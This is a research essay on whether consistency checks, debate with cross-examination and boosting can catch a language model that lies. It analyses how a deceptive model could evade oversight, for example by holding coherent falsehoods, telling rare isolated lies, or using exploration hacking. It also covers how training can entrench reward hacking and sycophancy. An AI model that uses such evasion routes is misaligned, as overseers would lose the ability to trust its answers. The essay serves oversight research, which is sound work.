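Exactness is a very strong assumption. With an exact check between two yes-or-no questions, anyone who knows the answer to one can work out the answer to the other. An overseer could then skip the intermediate questions, ask only about the endpoint, and work back along the path to the answer for x. That would be a random self-reduction with a single query, and nobody has one for most natural-language questions. Checks add more when the answers are long, such as plans or proofs, because an overseer may be able to tell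 that two long answers are consistent without being able to derive either from the other.

Many real constraints also work in only one direction. If ibuprofen is safe for everyone on warfarin, it is safe for a particular patient taking warfarin. But if it isn't safe for everyone, it may still be safe for her, so a model that answers the general question honestly can lie about the patient without contradicting itself.

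### False alarms

Real consistency checks sometimes fail even when both answers are true, perhaps because the overseer overlooked an exception. Suppose each check has an independent 2% chance of failing this way. An honest model then passes all 50 checks with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the overseer wrongly flags it about 64% of the time.

Allowing one failure per walk doesn't help enough. An honest model still exceeds the limit 26% of the time, and a model whose lie causes exactly one failure stays within it 37% of the time. Shorter walks cause fewer false alarms (about 18% with ten steps), but in the patient example, ten steps almost always leave at least one detail unchanged, so the endpoint is still too close to x.

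The overseer could instead run many walks and count the failures. Over 100 walks of 50 steps, an honest model would fail about 100 checks and a model whose only lie is about x would fail about 200, with a standard deviation of roughly ten. This difference would be large enough to tell the two models apart if false alarms were independent. However, a check between x and one of its neighbours that fails by mistake will probably fail in every walk that uses that edge. The overseer would therefore need to know how many failures an honest model produces on walks from x, and the average over other questions may not predict this well.

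### Coherent falsehoods

A model can be harder to catch if it lies coherently about a whole topic instead of giving a single false answer. All the checks within the topic then pass, and only checks that connect it to other topics can reveal a contradiction.

Suppose a model has fabricated an experiment. Its answers about the readings, calibration and dates can all agree with each other, and few questions link them to anything outside the experiment, such as how much electricity the laboratory used that week. If a walk within this topic has a 0.1% chance of leaving it at each step, 95% of walks are still inside after 50 steps. Reducing this to 5% would take about 3,000 steps, and an honest model would fail about 60 checks on a walk of that length if the false alarm rate were 2% per check. If no edges lead out of the topic, the walk never leaves it.

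The average-case guarantee doesn't rule this out either, because wrong answers on a rare topic add very little to the error rate. Linear functions have no isolated topics, because any two inputs belong to a common test. When only a few answers are wrong, most tests that include a wrong answer compare it with right ones, which is why the linearity test works so well.

Another option is to make sure that no single answer matters much. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) constructs protocols in which one untrusted prover convinces a verifier of the result of a long computation that relies on human judgements. The protocols work if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a few of the judgements wouldn't change the result, or if the judgements follow a low-degree polynomial. An isolated lie doesn't change the result of a robust computation, so nobody has to find it. This doesn't help with a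 question like the one about ibuprofen, where the overseer needs one particular answer to be true.

### Do false beliefs spread through a language model?

Whether consistency checks work in practice depends partly on how coherent a language model's falsehoods are. Research on knowledge editing gives some evidence about this. Researchers edit a model to change its answer to one factual question, then test whether its answers to related questions change accordingly. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

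Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a set of 5,000 such edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The prominent editing methods they tested failed to change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

Later work produced more coherent falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. The resulting beliefs often behaved much like real knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were brittle.

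Consistency checks should therefore have a good chance of finding a falsehood that comes from a narrow change to a model's weights, but a worse chance if many training documents support the falsehood. A deliberate lie may be harder to find than either, because a lying model can work out what its cover story implies, much as it can with a false statement in its prompt.

### Cross-examination in debate

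If a term changes meaning between answers, true answers can seem to conflict and false ones can seem to agree. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how often this happened in debates between people, which they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued for right and wrong answers to physics puzzles that confuse most people. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

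In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of an argument. Judges were unreliable even when they were clever, motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. The team then made the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, but a debater could still shift the meaning of a term between claims. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total displacement of ice and air doesn't, so no water spills. The debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true.

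The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a claim, and show the judge the reply. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that this works because the copy has no information about which meaning will be convenient later. If it picks one at random, its answers will contradict each other when the debater repeats the question. If it always picks the same one, the debater can attack whichever step is false under that meaning.

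Barnes and colleagues give a small example with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine, and defends this partly by claiming there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That is true if the range includes 5, but then the argument as a whole counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, its only prime is 7. Under cross-examination, the debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim about two primes false.

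Saving a copy of a language model is easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, you can query the same model with the later messages removed from its context. This also helps satisfy the random walk's assumption that answers are fixed in advance. It doesn't prevent a coherent falsehood, since all the copies can give answers consistent with the same false claim.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of a computation that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and uses far more memory than the judge can read. In an ordinary debate, she describes the memory at the halfway point, Bob challenges the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until one step is left. But an enormous number of memory states can match the same short description. Alice can have one state in mind if Bob challenges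 the first half and a different one if he challenges the second, so he may never isolate the error.

Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half he will challenge. If its answers are consistent, they form a fixed table of the entire computation. Since the result is false, the table must contain a wrong step, and Bob can reach it after 100 halvings. The judge then reads the few bits in that step. If Alice changes one of them to save her argument, Bob shows the judge what her earlier copy answered. If the copy's answers are inconsistent, he can repeat a question until it contradicts itself. The table can also include an exponentially long proof that Alice chooses, which extends the method to all of NEXP.

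Like the random walk, Bob has to find a failed check among many that pass. The walk finds it by chance, but Bob is supposed to know where it is, which saves the judge a great deal of work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate in which Alice writes the value of every gate in a circuit and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check it.

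### Evidence and objections

The evidence from human debates is much weaker than the theorem. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but Barnes said on AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The team couldn't save copies of human debaters, so instead, when a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier claim, both sides went back to that round and replayed the debate with the answer fixed. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

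The researchers also proposed, but had not tested, a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room and later answers the same question from the earlier context. If a debater accuses the opponent of changing an answer, the accuser's partner must guess which of the two answers came from the absent opponent, and a correct guess wins the debate. A reader objected that a team likely to lose should make the accusation anyway, because a blind guess is right half the time. Another suggested that a team should lose whenever its two members give different answers to a yes-or-no question. But then a dishonest opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree, and a dishonest team could agree to answer "yes" to everything.

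These problems come from the human substitute, and real copies of a model would avoid most of them. Other objections apply to AI debaters too. The proof assumes that Bob, as a copy of the same model, can predict what Alice's copies will answer. One reader doubted this because each debater might put all its effort into its own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters could share internal activations as well as weights, though it is uncertain how well this would work.

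Barnes and colleagues worry that training might never converge. Alice's copies must give matching answers that Bob can't predict. The team compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of players, in which all four players are copies of one another. Partners lose unless they make the same move, but they have no secret way to coordinate.

The assumption of optimal play is probably a more serious weakness. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks oversight methods by the hardest problems they could solve if the models played perfectly. A commenter pointed out that, if P and PSPACE differ, no machine people can build will play perfectly on such problems, so proofs about perfect play don't show that real models would be safe. Another replied that knowing what a method rewards in the ideal case is still useful. That is a reasonable defence of using the theorem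 to choose between methods, but it doesn't give an overseer a guarantee about any particular answer. Alice could also use an obfuscated argument of the kind *Debate update* describes, and Bob couldn't find the error.

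## How well does consistency checking across inputs work in practice?

Software testers have long compared a program's answers with each other, because they often can't tell whether a single answer is right. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits. A tester may have no way to look up sin(1.234), but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should return the same digits for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

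*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the general method. A metamorphic relation is a known relation between a program's correct outputs on related inputs. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to check that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must be as long as the shortest route from c to a.

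Chen and colleagues meant the method to follow up on tests that a program has already passed. Suppose a program searches for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. However, the program skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the right half of a list. Searching for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, exposes this fault because the program finds neither.

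A metamorphic relation is a much weaker requirement than a random self-reduction, because it doesn't require a way to compute one answer from the others. This makes the method usable for questions in ordinary language, but it also lets some errors through. For example, a program that returns twice the sine of every number always passes the sine test.

### From classifiers to language models

To run a metamorphic test, a tester chooses a relation, such as "paraphrasing a question doesn't change its answer". The tester then transforms an existing input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and compares the outputs. If they violate the relation, the tester still has to find out whether the program made a mistake or the transformation changed the meaning of the question.

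By 2011, researchers had published a survey of the method's uses in machine learning. For a classifier, which learns to sort examples into categories, one relation is that renaming the categories in the training data should change only the names in its predictions. In 2018, a system called DeepRoad used a generative neural network to change the weather in road scenes and checked whether driving software still chose a similar steering angle. CheckList, a 2020 test suite for language models, included some tests where the answer should stay the same, such as replacing a place name in a review, and others where it should move in a known direction, such as adding a complaint.

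Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found 44 papers that applied the method to language software, the earliest from 2018. They collected 191 relations from these papers, covering 24 tasks. Most of the relations require the output to stay the same when the input changes.

### False alarms in half a million tests

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests.

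The rate depended heavily on the relation being checked. It was close to zero for a check that two sentences implied by the same text don't contradict each other, and 80% for a check that swapping two names reverses the relation between them, so that "parent" becomes "child".

The researchers examined nearly a thousand of the violations by hand and judged that 62% were real mistakes by the model and 38% were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool they built, gives a range from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

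Most false alarms came from transformations that changed the input too much or too little. One was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers. It treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relationship to Charles I, although he was both. Earlier studies of language software reported false alarm rates of up to 57%, so the problem is not specific to large language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, attributes the problem to the ambiguity of language.

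Repeating a test doesn't reliably separate false alarms from real mistakes. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real mistakes. This is a problem for the random walk away from a question, where an overseer wants to average out false alarms over many walks.

If 38% of all the violations were false alarms, about 7% of all tests would produce one. If these false alarms were independent, a model that made no mistakes would pass all 50 checks of a random walk only about 3% of the time. An overseer could reduce false alarms by using only the most reliable relations, but those may not be enough to connect the important question to ordinary ones, as a walk requires. Newer models would probably also write better paraphrases than Hermes 2, which produced the more complex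 transformations in this study.

### Answers that no human can grade

Consistency checks are most valuable where people can't judge the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested such checks on chess, forecasts and legal decisions.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

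In another test, Fluri and colleagues played the move that Leela recommended and had it evaluate the new position. In one position from a master-level game, its estimated chance of winning dropped from 68% to 0% after the move. A novice could see from this drop that one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

Random testing missed many of the worst failures. A genetic algorithm that searched for positions with inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

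The legal tests showed a similar difference between random and targeted checks. One model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact of the case rarely changed its prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Finding that fact required looking inside the model, which an overseer who can only ask questions can't do.

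In the second legal task, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), it denied bail to a suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record. Hardly anyone would defend such a pair of decisions, even if they disagree about who should get bail.

### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

These checks suit forecasts because nobody can grade forecasts until the events happen. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a drug will succeed in its trial, and a 50% chance that the regulator will approve the drug if the trial succeeds. The chance of both success and approval should be 60% × 50% = 30%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly for that chance, its forecasts are inconsistent by 10 percentage points.

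Suppose each probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. An arbitrageur, who profits from inconsistent prices, would then be certain to make money. The arbitrageur sells a bet on "A and B" for 0.40, buys half a bet on A for 0.30, and buys a bet on B for 0.50 that is refunded if A doesn't happen.

| Outcome | Sell "A and B" | Buy half of A | Buy B, if A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
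| A and B | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| A but not B | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Not A | +0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |

The profit is 0.10 whatever happens, which is exactly the gap between the forecasts.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the guaranteed profit as a common measure for ten kinds of check. Its imaginary market follows a logarithmic rule, so inconsistencies yield more profit when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A forecaster fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01, about what an arbitrageur could earn if the forecaster gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The drug forecasts would narrowly fail, with a profit of about 0.011. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this kind of check on 41% of the examples based on prediction market questions and 66% of those based on news articles.

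Paleka and colleagues then compared the models' consistency with their accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For the check in the drug example, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. On the news questions, the models that were more consistent by this check were, if anything, less accurate.

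Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of these correlations. However, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best consistency checks probably measure more than general ability. Only a few models were tested, and all of them are now old.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next-day return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the answers together. It ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

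Both sets of correlations compare whole models. They can help an overseer choose a forecaster, but they reveal little about whether a particular forecast is right, so they provide only average-case information.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that inconsistency depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Irrelevant remarks, such as a guess of 70% that the user admits is uninformed, could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as inconsistent. When a single prompt contained all 14 questions, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Asking the questions together helps someone who needs usable forecasts, but an overseer looking for lies still has to question separate copies of the model.

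### Training models to pass the checks

If consistent models are usually more accurate, making a model more consistent might make it more accurate too. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that an arbitrageur would bet on. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to produce them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

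In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results by training a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. The small model received GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group of questions. Its training penalised inaccurate forecasts, inconsistent forecasts and large departures from the originals. On later questions, the revised forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% lower than the originals, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%.

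The training used the actual outcomes of past events, so this result doesn't show that consistency alone improves accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile the forecasts without training, the forecasts became perfectly consistent but their Brier score got 4% worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on a forecasting task reduced a model's guaranteed losses on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks by 15% overall. But the model got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

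Training on consistency alone has had mixed effects on accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. Rewarding such a system only for consistency, without using the right answers, raised its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 42.0% to 51.5%. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the trained system scored 59.0%, compared with 61.0% for an untrained one. A likely explanation is that this training, like a majority vote, pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often, which helps only if that answer is right.

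Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore irrelevant cues. For example, a sycophantic model may correctly give 7 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, but agree with a user who suggests 14. The developer records the model's answer to the neutral question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains the user's suggestion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this method with one that makes the model's internal activations similar for both prompts. Matching the answers defended better against jailbreaks, while matching the activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

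The method relies on a good answer to the neutral question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the answer isn't good. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for a total of 602 runs. Matching activations reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored) by an average of 55 percentage points, but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Across all the methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models made them less sycophantic.

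Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each behaviour was. The sycophantic models nearly always responded with the same kind of praise and agreement, even to neutral prompts, so the training reinforced it. Reward hacking took many forms, and the training tended to remove it.

Consistency may not fully explain the drop in reward hacking, because simply training the models on one of their own answers per prompt also reduced it, by about seven points, and did not increase sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy also depended on the starting model. In a comparison of Llama models, it was about 20 points for the base versions and close to zero for the versions already trained to follow instructions.

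Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a stable behaviour like sycophancy. If they are right, this training would not penalise a model that tells the same lie about ibuprofen however the question is worded, and it might make the lie harder to remove.

A model can also become consistent by changing the answer that was right. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state predict what they do. If a model claims to refuse certain requests but complies with them, it can become consistent either by refusing or by stating a more permissive rule. An overseer who wants the model to refuse would have to reward refusal separately.

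### What a pass and a failure show

When a constraint is exact, one failure proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. The drug forecasts become consistent if the chance of a successful trial rises from 60% to 80%, if the chance of approval after a success rises from 50% to 67%, or if the chance of both falls from 40% to 30%. The overseer needs other information to choose among these corrections.

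Most constraints on ordinary questions are not exact, and then a failure may not even show that there is a mistake. Cho and colleagues had the correct answers to their original questions, so they could compare the results of their checks with the truth. Their rounded figures, as shares of all tests, were as follows:

| | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
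| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong. The share was 48% among tests that failed and 34% among those that passed, so one check only slightly changed the odds that the original answer was wrong. In some of the failed tests, the original answer was right and the follow-up answer was wrong. Those failures are useful to a developer who wants to find faults of any kind, but much less useful to an overseer who needs the answer to one particular question.

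The checks missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way. Adding more checks of the same kind may therefore not help much.

Passing a consistency check is stronger evidence that an answer is true when a false answer would have been more likely to fail. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the checks on paraphrases and opposites without knowing anything. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain of a single absurd outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly coherent on any set of events.

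A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on the same check. Fluri and colleagues simulated such training by prompting GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before giving a forecast. The rate of serious inconsistencies fell from 11% to 3% for opposite questions but rose from 13% to 17% for paraphrases. A developer who checked only opposite questions would have concluded that the model had become more consistent in general. An overseer should therefore reserve some kinds of check for testing.

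## Can reweighting training toward failures give a worst-case guarantee?

An overseer who finds wrong answers, for example through consistency checks, can also retrain the model with more weight on the questions it failed. Repeating this might eventually leave no questions that the model fails. Game theory shows when this would work, but the conditions are strict.

### A game between questions and models

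*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes a game in which a trainer picks a model and an adversary picks a question. The trainer loses a point if the model answers wrongly. Both may choose at random, so the adversary's strategy is a distribution over questions and the trainer's is a mixture of models.

Moving second looks like an advantage, because that player can respond to the other's choice. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference if both players can randomize and have finitely many options:

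max over distributions (min over models of the error rate) = min over mixtures (max over questions of the chance of error).

On the left, the adversary commits to a distribution, and the trainer responds with the best model for it. On the right, the trainer commits to a mixture of models, and the adversary picks the question on which that mixture does worst. The theorem therefore turns average-case guarantees into a per-question guarantee. If for every distribution some model has an error rate of at most 10%, then a single mixture has at most a 10% chance of being wrong on any given question.

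For example, suppose there are three questions and three models, each of which gets a different question wrong. Any distribution over the questions gives at least one of them a probability of 1/3 or less, and the model that fails that question has an error rate of at most 1/3. An equal mixture of the three models is wrong on each question with probability 1/3, and their majority answer is always right. But if all three models also get a fourth question wrong, the adversary can always ask that one, and every mixture of them will answer it incorrectly.

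### Finding the mixture by boosting

Boosting is a way to find such a mixture. It trains a model on weighted questions, gives more weight to the ones the model gets wrong, trains another model with the new weights, and repeats. The final answer to a question is the majority vote of the models.

Suppose there are N yes-or-no questions with equal weights that add up to 1, and each model has an error rate of at most 10% under the weights it was trained on. After each round, the trainer multiplies the weight of every failed question by 3 and divides the weight of every other question by 3. The total weight then shrinks to at most

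0.1 × 3 + 0.9 / 3 = 0.6

of what it was. If the majority is wrong on a question, at least half of the models failed it. Its weight therefore rose at least as often as it fell, and is still at least 1/N. After T rounds the total is at most 0.6^T, so no such question can exist once 0.6^T is below 1/N. For a million questions, this takes 28 rounds.

In general, if the error rate is at most ½ − γ in every round, the right choice of multiplier leaves no failures after more than

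ln N / (2γ²)

rounds. Freund and Schapire's 1996 algorithm uses eight times as many rounds. They also mention a more sophisticated version, AdaBoost, which doesn't need to know γ in advance.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, so in theory the method can cover an enormous number of questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10^470 questions of 100 tokens. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1,082. At an error rate of 10%, γ is 0.4, and the formula gives about 3,400 rounds. The exact factor of 0.6 lowers this to about 2,100. The table uses exact factors.

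| Error rate in each round | Factor by which the total weight shrinks | Rounds for a million questions | Rounds for all 100-token questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.980 | 677 | about 53,000 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 28 | about 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.199 | 9 | about 670 |

A model can make the same error on every wording of a question, in which case a majority vote over the wordings returns that error. Boosting avoids this because each new model has to do well on the questions that earlier models got wrong. If the models all make the same error on a question, the weight on that question grows until a new model either answers it correctly or exceeds the permitted error rate.

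### What remains when no mixture works

Suppose that every model up to a certain size gets at least 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Different models may fail on different questions. Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, from 1995, shows that there is still a fixed set of questions on which every somewhat smaller model does barely better than a coin flip.

Impagliazzo's construction gave a set containing 1% of the questions in this example. According to *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009), Holenstein was the first to construct a set of the optimal size, which is twice the error rate, or 2%. The set can't in general be larger, because a model that guesses on 2% of questions and answers the rest correctly is wrong on only 1%.

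Complexity theorists state the lemma for circuits. In *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, Klivans and Servedio show that Impagliazzo's construction is itself a boosting algorithm. If no hard-core set existed, some small circuit would beat a coin flip on every sufficiently large set of questions. Boosting could combine these circuits into a larger one that is wrong on less than 1% of all questions, which contradicts the lemma's assumption. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) notes that Nisan found another proof, which uses the minimax theorem.

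The combined circuit contains one small circuit for each round of boosting, so the lemma covers only circuits whose size is at most proportional to γ² times the original limit. If the small circuits must beat a coin flip by ten percentage points, they can be only about 1% of the original limit, ignoring constants. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this loss is unavoidable.

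If boosting gets stuck, the questions with the most weight are the ones that the training procedure can't get right, and an overseer might decide not to rely on AI for those. However, the lemma concerns what models of a given size can compute. Boosting may also get stuck because a model knows the answer to one of these questions and lies about it, and an overseer can't tell from the question weights alone whether the model is lying or unable to compute the answer.

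### How strong the premise is

The trainer only has to do slightly better than chance, but it must do so for every possible weighting of the questions. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls this a strong assumption. Some weightings put all the weight on one question, so for every question the trainer must be able to produce a model that answers it correctly.

The minimax theorem also works in reverse. If some mixture has at most a 10% chance of error on every question, then under any distribution at least one of its models has an error rate of at most 10%. The premise and the conclusion are therefore equivalent. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) proves a related result for settings where some errors matter more than others. On yes-or-no questions, any learner that beats a coin flip can be boosted into the strongest possible learner, so none is limited to an intermediate level of accuracy.

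Nobody can prove that training a neural network meets this premise. UK AISI points out that learning theory guarantees convergence to a near-optimal model only for convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one. Neural network training doesn't have this property. A model might also resist training by avoiding the answers that training would reinforce, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. In that case, adding weight to a question might never change the model's answer.

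### When the judge is wrong

Boosting needs to know which answers are wrong. In oversight, this information comes from a judge, and reweighting greatly magnifies the judge's mistakes.

Suppose the judge is wrong about 0.1% of questions and the model answers every question truthfully. The judge then marks the model as failing on exactly those 0.1%. With the multipliers above, the weight of each of these questions relative to the others grows ninefold every round.

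| Rounds of reweighting | Share of training weight on the judge's mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 87% |

After three rounds, a truthful model has an apparent error rate of 42%. To get back below 10%, the next model has to give the false answers that the judge expects. If boosting succeeds, the models' majority vote agrees with the judge on every question, including the ones the judge gets wrong. With ordinary training, the judge's mistakes would keep their original weight of 0.1%.

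AdaBoost would be faster still. It chooses its multiplier so that the failed questions make up exactly half of the new total weight, so the judge's mistakes would have half the weight after one round. Blanc and colleagues note that AdaBoost has long been known to perform poorly with incorrect labels, which researchers attribute to its tendency to put a lot of weight on a few examples.

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) also say that one reason developers usually minimize the average error is that minimizing the worst error is sensitive to outliers. They prove that eliminating the last few training errors is sometimes crucial for doing well on new examples, and they propose versions of their method that tolerate outliers.

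Smooth boosting limits the damage from the judge's mistakes by capping each question's weight at B times its original share. B is then the maximum density ratio between the reweighted distribution and the original one. If the judge is wrong about 0.1% of questions and B is 100, its mistakes never have more than 10% of the weight. But the cap also weakens the guarantee. A theorem in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (2020) allows the final vote to be wrong, or right by only a narrow margin, on up to 1/B of the training examples, which is 1% here.

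Raising B to 1,000 would reduce this fraction to 0.1%, but the judge's mistakes could then take up all the weight. Capping therefore can't produce a useful guarantee below the judge's error rate, and the guarantee it does give is average-case.

If a lie is accepted by the judge, it is marked as correct, so its weight falls by a factor of three in each round. Reweighting therefore directs training away from the model's most successful deceptions.

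### Questions that nobody has listed

Training 3,400 models would be expensive but conceivable. Keeping track of weights for 10^470 questions is impossible. The trainer could calculate the weight of any question on demand by checking how many earlier models failed it, but would still have to find the questions with high weights.

Freund and Schapire acknowledge that in practice a booster has only a labelled training set. Boosting can eliminate every failure in that set, but learning theory then bounds only the error rate on new questions from the same distribution, which is again an average-case guarantee.

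No reweighting can put weight on a lie so rare that no question in the training set triggers it. Reweighting can therefore correct a rare lie only if someone finds a question that triggers it, or one similar enough that the correction carries over. A random self-reduction doesn't require this search, because its queries avoid most errors wherever they are.

### Training and deploying a mixture

The minimax theorem guarantees a mixture of models, which may work even when every model in it fails on some question. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) treats finding a mixture of solutions as a weaker goal than finding one solution that does well in the worst case. Its method assumes an oracle that returns a nearly optimal model for any distribution. *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018) objects that, even if such an oracle existed, calling it in every round would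 take too much computation for real applications.

A vote of 3,400 models also takes 3,400 times as much compute per answer as a single model. More rounds of training can reduce this. *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017) notes that with enough extra rounds, a large majority of the models is right on each question in the sample. If that majority is at least 80%, an overseer could query eleven models at random and take the majority answer, which would be wrong at most about 1.2% of the time.

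A single new model trained to imitate the vote would take less compute to run, but it may differ from the vote on some questions. Its developer would again know only how often they differ on average. Voting also requires short answers that different models can give in the same form, so it doesn't directly apply to research plans or long programs.

### Does extra weight change what a large network learns?

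Developers usually reweight the training of a single network instead of building a mixture. Researchers have tested this mostly on examples with known labels, where a judge's mistakes matter little. Even then, the extra weight sometimes has almost no effect.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 pictures of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to how often a network predicted "dog".

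Byrd and Lipton compared individual answers by taking a majority vote over nine training runs for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test picture. Single runs with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Voting raises the first figure somewhat, but the weights evidently made little difference. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

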